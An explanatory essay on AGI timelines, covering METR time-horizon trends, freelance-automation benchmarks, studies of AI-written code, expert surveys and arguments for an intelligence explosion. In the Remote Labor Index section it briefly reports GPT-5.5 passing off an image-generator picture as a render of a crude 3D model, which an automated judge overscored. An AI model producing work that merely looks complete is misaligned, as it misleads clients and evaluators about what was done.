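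METR warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, so when a model completes nearly all of them, there is very little evidence about the task length at which its success rate would fall to half.

METR therefore added much longer tasks, and some more open-ended ones, for an update in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled it *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, which describes the problem fairly. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

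### From a day's work to a month's

A working month is about 167 hours, or 13.9 times Opus 4.6's 12 hours. If the trend continued, a model would reach that length after 3.8 doublings. When that would happen depends on how long each doubling takes.

| Time per doubling | Time from 12 to 167 hours | Date, counting from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's January estimate of the trend since 2024) | 11 months | January 2027 |
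| 4 months | 15 months | May 2027 |
| 207 days (close to the seven-month trend since 2019) | 26 months | April 2028 |

Astra offers a rough check on the four-month doubling time in the middle row. If a working week is 40 hours, Astra's horizon is 1.74 doublings above Opus 4.6's. OpenAI released Astra seven months after Opus 4.6, so each doubling took about four months. The match may be partly luck, because METR changed the tasks in between and "about a working week" is imprecise.

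There are reasons to expect a slower pace. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on computing. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and engineers adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. A company can easily multiply a small expense, but not one that already takes up much of its budget. The November figure of 3.6 months shows no sign of this slowdown yet.

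The same proportional increase in the length of tasks an AI can complete may not always mean the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid growth in time horizons after GPT-4 came from models moving through the 2-to-30-minute range. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with length, so his finding casts less doubt on more recent growth.

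Even if a model reaches a 167-hour horizon on schedule, it won't be able to do every month-long job. The tasks used to measure the horizon are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. A 50% horizon also means that half the attempts at tasks of that length fail. This is tolerable if a test catches the failures, but it takes much more work if a person has to look for them.

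METR gives another reason not to equate an 8-hour horizon with a day of a professional's work. The people it times are new to each project. Someone who already knows the project would work faster and might finish an 8-hour METR task in only an hour or two.

Time horizons also differ greatly between fields, and a single figure given for a model applies to software tasks. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

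### Work without an answer key

The November update included tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but the results fit Marcus's explanation of why models do best where a computer can check the answers.

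Data from the AI companies suggest a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He estimated that the horizon for an 80% success rate on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tests were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Some of that difference comes from whose speed is used to measure a task's length. Naam notes that an expert may finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled people METR times. Allowing for the full factor of ten would reduce the gap to between three and four times. He also raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, so his 16-minute figure depends on his judgement. Outsiders can't make the same estimate for every company. In METR's *Independent Assessment of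 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI agents on whole jobs, both in software and in other fields. It includes 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human reviewers compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

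The best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects when the index began. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5 because reviewers had scored only 218 of its projects by then.) The best score rose about sixfold in less than a year. But the testers also improved the harness and raised the spending limit from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, so better models don't account for the whole rise.

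Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, but succeeded at only 4.2% of freelance projects with a median length of 11.5 hours. Models also did no worse on longer projects than on shorter ones, although METR's method assumes that success falls as tasks get longer. They could finish some coding or digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at jobs a person could do quickly, such as transcribing music.

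Earlier agents often failed in ways any client would notice, such as truncated videos and houses that changed shape from one view to the next. Some newer failures are harder to spot. When GPT-5.5 was asked for a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture of it, it made a crude model and used a separate image generator to make an attractive picture. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety tried out gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the score from human reviewers.

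These scores could still overstate how much of a freelancer's job AI can do. The index leaves out work that involves talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could replace a whole profession.

### More code, but not much more software

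AI should have its largest effect in software, where the field evidence is also the most detailed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it goes in.

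The company met its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. But other things changed at the company too. He and colleagues compared each developer's progress with that of coworkers in the same month and attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI, their main estimate. Two stricter methods gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

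The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. The value of the extra code is less clear. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and many of the remaining reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring, but that measure misses outages and code that will be hard to maintain.

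Adopting AI also raised a developer's output much more in newer projects, by 44% in code collections created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the second figure could be due to chance. Old code tends to depend on decisions that nobody wrote down, and METR's tasks leave out that kind of context. The newer projects also used more modern technology, however, so age may not fully explain the difference. The company gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools and encouraged them to experiment, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

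*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. With all the tools together, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but they worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software.

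The usual comparison of a 180% increase in commits with a 30% increase in releases slightly exaggerates the loss between the two. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work without supervision, because those agents can't release software themselves. Without those agents, commits increased by 140%, which is still nearly five times the increase in releases.

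Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, test the program and decide whether it is ready. In their model, output at each stage depends on the work that arrives from the stage before, X, and the human effort at this stage, H. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If we give them equal weight for illustration, output is

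Y = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26% unless people also put in more effort.

Customers may be another bottleneck. The number of new apps rose in three of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined and changed little in the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, but the data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

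### Profits and freelance demand

Surveys suggest that the effect on profits is smaller still. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reported a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey with 1,719 responses from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. The share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit was 37%, the same as a year earlier. Among organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22%.

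This is weak evidence about the size of the effect, because respondents estimated it themselves and a company whose gain grew from 1% to 10% of profit would count the same in both years. But if agents were already doing large amounts of work at low cost, we would expect more companies to have noticed.

Freelance clients can switch to AI without reorganising anything, so their market should react sooner. It has reacted, but only modestly. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 49,610 freelancers on Upwork between 2021 and early 2026. Demand for the kinds of work most exposed to language models fell by about 7%. Education, job history and ratings became less useful for predicting who would get hired, while price became more useful. Some work has grown, however. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found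 larger budgets and more hours for projects related to AI.

### Slow adoption or limited ability

Perhaps the systems are already very capable and companies are slow to use them well. He and colleagues note that the computers companies bought from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only when the companies also reorganised their work. Their own results fit this pattern, since developers' output rose by only about 12% when they first used AI and kept growing as they used it more. Redesigning a company's procedures takes much longer than trying the technology, which people have done quickly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet.

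Slow adoption can't explain the failures on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, though, because no company had to change its procedures for the test. The agents had the brief, more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours, and the best agent still failed at 84% of the projects. A better harness might have helped, and Astra might do better than Fable 5. Still, the result is strong evidence that the systems tested were less general than their scores in software and mathematics suggested.

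In software, slow adoption probably explains more. The models can clearly write useful code, and much of the delay comes after the code is written. But human reviewers may be there out of habit, which would be an adoption problem, or because they catch mistakes that the AI can't, which would be a limit of the system. Counts of pull requests and releases look the same either way.

A company could test whether its low-risk AI-written code changes need human review by accepting a random half of them without it, then comparing outages and repair costs a year later. If the two halves did equally well, the reviews had slowed work unnecessarily.

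Studying companies that keep the same model would also help show whether adoption or ability is the problem. A company's gains should keep growing for years as people learn to use the model if the problem is adoption, but level off until a better model arrives if it is ability. He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of new models from that of growing experience but couldn't, because both came at the same time. An invented release date they tested, in August 2025, appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

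New companies provide another comparison, since they have no old procedures to change. If slow adoption is the main obstacle, small firms that rely on AI from the start should produce far more per person than established firms in many trades. If they do so in software but not in architecture or animation, the main obstacle is more likely to be the limits of the AI systems.

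## What surveys and named forecasts say about when

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive range from 2027 to well into the next century. The forecasters disagree about AI, but they also answered different questions, and a small change in a question can move the answer by decades.

### Every task or every occupation

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers 2,778 of them gave in autumn 2023. AI Impacts asked some researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. It told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore jobs such as jury service where being human is an advantage in itself.

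The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. This gap is strange, because a machine that can do every task can presumably do all of a surgeon's job.

The gap existed in 2016, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and remains in the newest survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the latest dates.

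| Year of survey | Researchers | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they offer some possibilities. Only the question about tasks came with the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation group also had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers first, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about a hard case probably makes the whole achievement seem further off. (The most popular category for the last jobs was computing and mathematics, which has not aged well.)

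Another change in wording doubled the predicted wait for the question about tasks. AI Impacts asked half the researchers for the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance after a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first version and 34 in the second. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

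AI Impacts got 2047 by fitting a curve to each researcher's answers and then averaging the curves, so it is not the date a typical researcher gave. If half the researchers think something is 90% likely by a certain year and the other half think it is 10% likely, the average is 50%, although nobody thinks the odds are even.

The 2042 figure in the newest survey is also dated, because the researchers answered before GPT-5 or any of the 2026 models existed. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences.

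Survey results can depend as much on who answers as on how the questions are worded. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that in an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, while 72 came from a conference on AGI. People who have chosen to work on AGI are more likely than their colleagues to think it can be built.

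A Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026 used a lower bar than AI Impacts did. It asked about a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, 24.3% expected one within two years, and 19.4% expected one in three to five. But 52.4% said that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. These shares total 118.4%, so at least 18% must have thought both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it is here or will be within five years. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but the definition clearly makes a difference.

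### A median of 2050, on one condition

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at forecasting many kinds of events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from April and May 2026. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

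This is a demanding definition, because a single occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay AGI. A footnote in the same article describes the milestone differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That standard is harder to meet because AI must outperform the best humans, but easier because it excludes physical work and allows some exceptions.

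The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. The institute also asked when AGI would arrive, assuming it arrived before 2100, and the median expert answer was 2050. For superforecasters, the figures were 80% and 2047. These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or never, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 50%), rather than 50%.

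| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which would be in the late 2050s. (This is only approximate, because the medians may come from different people.)

The panelists were predicting whether more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, not whether it would exist. A similar question caused trouble in an earlier round. The institute reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated the figure in that form. But the institute had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the closest description. Someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose it would give the same answer as someone who saw a 23% chance that everyone would.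 According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording after critics pointed this out. Another critic considered it a major flaw that panelists had to choose among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and couldn't answer "none of these" (*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's*).

The panel's short-range answers suggest that many experts expect progress to slow sharply. METR's 80% time horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a doubling about every seven months. But the median expert didn't expect the horizon to reach eight hours until 2030, which is only another 1.2 doublings over at least three years. Superforecasters expected it to reach eight hours in 2028.

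Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two long-running AGI questions, and the forecasts also depend heavily on the definition. A "weakly general" system has to pass a fairly easy Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn to play the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A "general" system has to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions in many academic fields, solve programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from the instructions. Forecasters have usually expected the general system several years after the weakly general one. Much of that gap could reflect expectations about robotics, since only the general system has to assemble the car. Someone who agrees with Morris and colleagues that AGI does not need a body should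 therefore give less weight to the date for the general system.

### Dates from a model

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, calculates its forecast dates from trends and publishes its assumptions. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research in 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of Kokotajlo's collaborators, explains that Kokotajlo considered 2027 the single most likely year, though his median was already 2028. The forecasts have since moved both earlier and later.

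| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI rapidly improving itself | 2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| Around the start of 2026 | AI that can code autonomously | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 (all the forecasters) |

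The second row comes from HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which also says that the group then expected superintelligence in 2034. The rows use different milestones, so they can't be compared exactly. An automated coder is good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that the company would rather have it alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Neither is AGI as most people define it, because it wouldn't have to be able to do a lawyer's job, for example.

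The original model extended the trend in time horizons until it reached the length an automated coder would need. But nobody knows what that length is. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of it from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

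By August the group preferred to base its forecast on how much AI speeds up the companies' programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) subtract 1 from the speedup, estimate how quickly the remainder doubles, and extend the trend. Suppose AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months. They will be five times as fast after three doublings, or 18 months. If an automated coder has to make them 20 times as fast, it will take about 31 months. The method is reasonable, but someone still has to choose how large a speedup to require.

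Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, made the latest change to their forecast because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, largely thanks to AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is much closer to AGI, will arrive before 2028. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development.

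Some people who expect rapid progress also think these forecasts go too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that others are treating a possibility as the expected outcome. Naam, whose data on work at OpenAI and Google appeared in the last section, raises a more basic objection. He found that the time horizon for OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If he is right, the group has measured the trend accurately but on the wrong kind of task.

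### Named forecasts and the interests behind them

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has brought forward his date for AGI. In December 2025 he said it could be five to ten years away, or between 2030 and 2035. By May 2026 his estimate was about 2030, and in October it was 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In April he had said that AI still needed to keep learning from experience, remember better and reason more consistently. His date therefore depends on researchers solving these problems within about three years.

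His colleague Shane Legg has changed his mind much less. In 2011 he gave 2028 as his central date for human-level AI, and in 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he saw about a 50% chance of it by then. He has since used the term "minimal AGI" for a system that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can, which is a much easier standard to meet than outperforming the best tenth of professionals in every office job.

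In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there will be an AI that could "autonomously build its own successor", as quoted in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and puts the chance of it at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also gives even odds that AI will be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after it becomes able to do them.

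The best-known doubters have different reasons. Yann LeCun thinks machines will eventually match people, but language models are the wrong way to get there. He argues that a system trained mainly on text can't learn how the physical world works, or plan by predicting the effects of its actions. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said that AI agents couldn't remember what people taught them, and that his years working on self-driving cars at Tesla had shown him how long it takes to turn an impressive demonstration into a reliable product. He said this before the models of 2026, and Astra's success at unfamiliar games weakens part of his case, but Hassabis's list also includes the problem of lasting memory.

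Gary Marcus, whose objections came up in connection with Astra, called *AI 2027* a work of fiction. His bet with Miles Brundage is weak evidence of what he believes, though it is often taken as a forecast. At odds of ten to one, the bet favours Marcus unless AI has more than a 91% chance of managing eight of the ten tasks, so even someone who thought AI would probably succeed could sensibly have taken his side.

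Almost all these people have something at stake. Hassabis sells AI, and the prospect of AGI helps attract customers, staff and investment. He has also admitted he uses urgent language partly to make governments and the public take AGI seriously. LeCun left Meta to start a company that builds the kind of AI he recommends instead of language models. Marcus has staked much of his reputation on the limits of those models.

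The people who most fear AI also have a reason to give early dates, because a danger two years away is a better argument for a pause than one 20 years away. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause in the same article as their new forecast. They could still be sincere, since anyone who believed the forecast might well want a pause. But sellers of AI and people who want to stop them both have a reason to give early dates, so their agreement on one may not be independent confirmation.

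The forecasters who warn of danger also share much of their evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small circle of organisations whose members often know one another. Several of their November forecasts rest on METR's heavily redacted report about Anthropic. If the report is wrong, those forecasts will tend to be wrong together.

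*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its panelists' forecasts were of much slower progress than lab leaders have warned about. The panelists have less reason than lab leaders to favour an early date, but most of them can't see unreleased models, as lab leaders can, so their forecasts aren't necessarily more accurate.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

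Early AI researchers were far too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress, at least on tests and mathematics.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance, and the experts an 8.6% chance, of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad when it did, in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The panel did only slightly better in 2026. Its median forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year were between 3 and 3.5 hours, but Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed.

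Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 expected it to take 22 years before AI could prove theorems worth publishing in top mathematics journals, and 27 years before it could solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In *AI #196*, from November 2026, Mowshowitz reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem. If the proof holds and Claude did most of the work, the 27-year estimate was more than 20 years too long.

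People who follow AI for a living have been surprised too. Mowshowitz says that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the acceleration he now sees. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz adds that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while METR's estimate is about 2.

Past revisions have been too erratic to support correcting for this by moving every forecast earlier, even though a forecaster who expects to give an earlier date next year should give it now. AI Impacts' date for machines that can do every task moved from 2061 to 2042 in eight years. It moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 in the following year, when the researchers' dates for individual tasks moved by an average of one year. Forecasters also sometimes move their dates later. Malcolm Murray,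 an AI risk expert, said around the start of 2026 that many people had done so over the previous year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was, according to HotNews.ro. Anyone who did the same would have had to move their date earlier again within months.

A forecaster who did well on tests might still be bad at predicting AGI. The philosopher Émile Torres has cited a 2012 study which found that experts' long-term AI predictions were no more accurate than other people's, according to Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*. Such a study can check only predictions whose dates have passed, so it doesn't show whether today's experts are better. But they get very little practice at forecasting AGI, because it arrives at most once.

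The surprises are also concentrated in work that a computer can check, above all mathematics and programming. They are good evidence that AI will keep improving faster than most experts expect in those fields, but weaker evidence about jobs in which success is hard to define. The stricter definitions of AGI depend on whichever of those jobs AI masters last. If AI had a 99% chance of mastering each of 100 occupations by a certain year, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 37% chance of mastering all of them. The real figure would be higher, because an advance in one occupation often helps in another. Still, a forecaster whose date for mathematics was 20 years too late could be roughly right about when AI will master the last office job.

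One way to find out is to ask the same forecasters about messier work, such as the share of freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index that AI will complete a year from now. If those forecasts also proved much too low, that would be a better reason to expect AGI early than another surprise in mathematics.

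## Whether human-level AI would lead quickly to superintelligence

People who agree on when human-level AI will arrive can still disagree about what would happen next. Kurzweil expected the singularity 16 years after a machine matches people. Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would more likely take years than decades. Goertzel (2015), in a review also titled *Superintelligence*, agreed with Bostrom that 16 years was much too long, and quoted a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which the whole process takes about four years. Bostrom, Goertzel and Yudkowsky all relied on the idea that AI would speed up the development of better AI.

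### The argument for an intelligence explosion

Good argued in 1965 that his ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, since design is an intellectual activity. Those machines could then design even better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and said that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

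Vernor Vinge added an argument about speed in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Most animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows. People can imagine the result of an action before trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge thought that minds quicker than ours would produce a similar jump in speed. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* quotes his prediction of an "intellectual runaway" that might surprise even the researchers who set it off.

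The philosopher David Chalmers turned these ideas into a formal argument in *The Singularity* (2010). The following version combines all three:

1. People will build an AI that is at least as good as they are at designing AI.
2. That AI will be able to design a better one.
3. Each gain in ability makes the next gain no harder to reach for the system that now attempts it.
4. Nothing will interrupt the process, such as a war, a shortage of chips or a decision to stop.
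5. Therefore, AI will far surpass people soon after it matches them.

Chalmers supported the step from human-level AI to something better by arguing that engineers can usually extend a method that works. Some methods can't be extended. For example, having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve that method to produce superintelligence. Goertzel's chain of minds, his answer to McDermott's charge of circularity, also supports this step. But neither argument shows that the improvements would keep coming at a good pace. That depends on the third premise, which is the one the overall argument relies on most.

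Chalmers used "soon" to mean within decades, so someone could accept his whole argument and still expect superintelligence to take longer than Kurzweil predicted.

Critics often complain that "intelligence" is too vague a word for an argument like this. Goertzel thinks Chalmers answers them well by saying that intelligence can be a mixture of many abilities, as long as some of the important ones keep improving with technology. This is enough to start the process, but not to show that it ends in superintelligence. An AI that kept getting better only at designing AI would satisfy the third premise without being a superintelligence. Somebody, or some AI, would still have to apply that skill to law, medicine, politics and everything else.

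### A simple growth model

We can make the third premise more precise. Let A be the ability of AI systems to do AI research, and suppose that their rate of progress depends on A in this way:

dA/dt = A^p

Everything depends on the exponent p. If p is greater than 1, A reaches infinity in a finite time. If p equals 1, A grows exponentially, and if p is less than 1 it grows more slowly than that. Starting from A = 1, the solution is e^t when p is 1, and otherwise

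A = (1 − (p − 1)t)^(−1/(p − 1))

| Time | A if p = 0.5 | A if p = 1 | A if p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 1.98 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

The three cases look fairly similar at time 1, halfway to the explosion. An observer with imprecise data could easily mistake one for another, and once the difference was obvious, little time would be left to act on it.

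Each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before, which is about 1.4 times as long when p is 0.5 and about 0.7 times as long when p is 1.5. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay implies that p is 2. He began with computing speed doubling every two years and supposed that AIs did the research. Once their speed had doubled, the next doubling would take them one year, the one after that six months, and the one after that three. Including the first two years, these times add up to four years. Yudkowsky later disowned parts of the essay, and his calculation assumes that research takes nothing but thinking.

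An infinite result is a sign that the model no longer holds, since p would have to fall as the systems approached the physical limits Kurzweil acknowledged.

The model also doesn't specify a unit of time, and the length of that unit matters as much as p. With p at 0.5, A takes 18 units to reach 100. If a unit is one month, that is a year and a half, which most people would call quick. If a unit is ten years, then even with p at 1.5 the explosion is 20 years away. Showing that p is below 1 therefore rules out an explosion, but not a rapid rise to superintelligence.

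### Harder ideas, scarce chips and slow experiments

One thing that could hold p down is that researchers find the easy improvements first. Suppose that the percentage growth in A depends on the amount of research done, R, divided by a difficulty that rises with A:

(dA/dt)/A = R/A^β

If AI does all the research, and R rises in line with A, the right-hand side is A^(1 − β) and p is 2 − β. The explosion therefore happens if β is less than 1. This means each doubling of ability can make the next one harder, as long as it is less than twice as hard, because the improved system is also better at research.

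The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured something similar in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), and found that doubling the density of computer chips had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This figure is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it looks, though sceptics often cite it. The number of transistors on a chip rose about a million-fold over the same period, so the difficulty rose far more slowly than the number of transistors. If we measure A in transistors, β is only about 0.2.

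But a millionfold increase in transistors per chip doesn't produce a million times as much research. If it made computers only ten times as useful to researchers, β would be about 1.3 and p about 0.7, which is too low for an explosion. The same history can therefore support either side, depending on how much the extra computing helps research, which nobody has measured well.

The amount of research might also fail to keep up with A. AIs that do research are easy to copy, unlike human researchers, but each copy needs chips to run on, and experiments need chips too, often the same ones. An AI could design a better chip, but someone would still have to build a factory to make it, which usually takes years.

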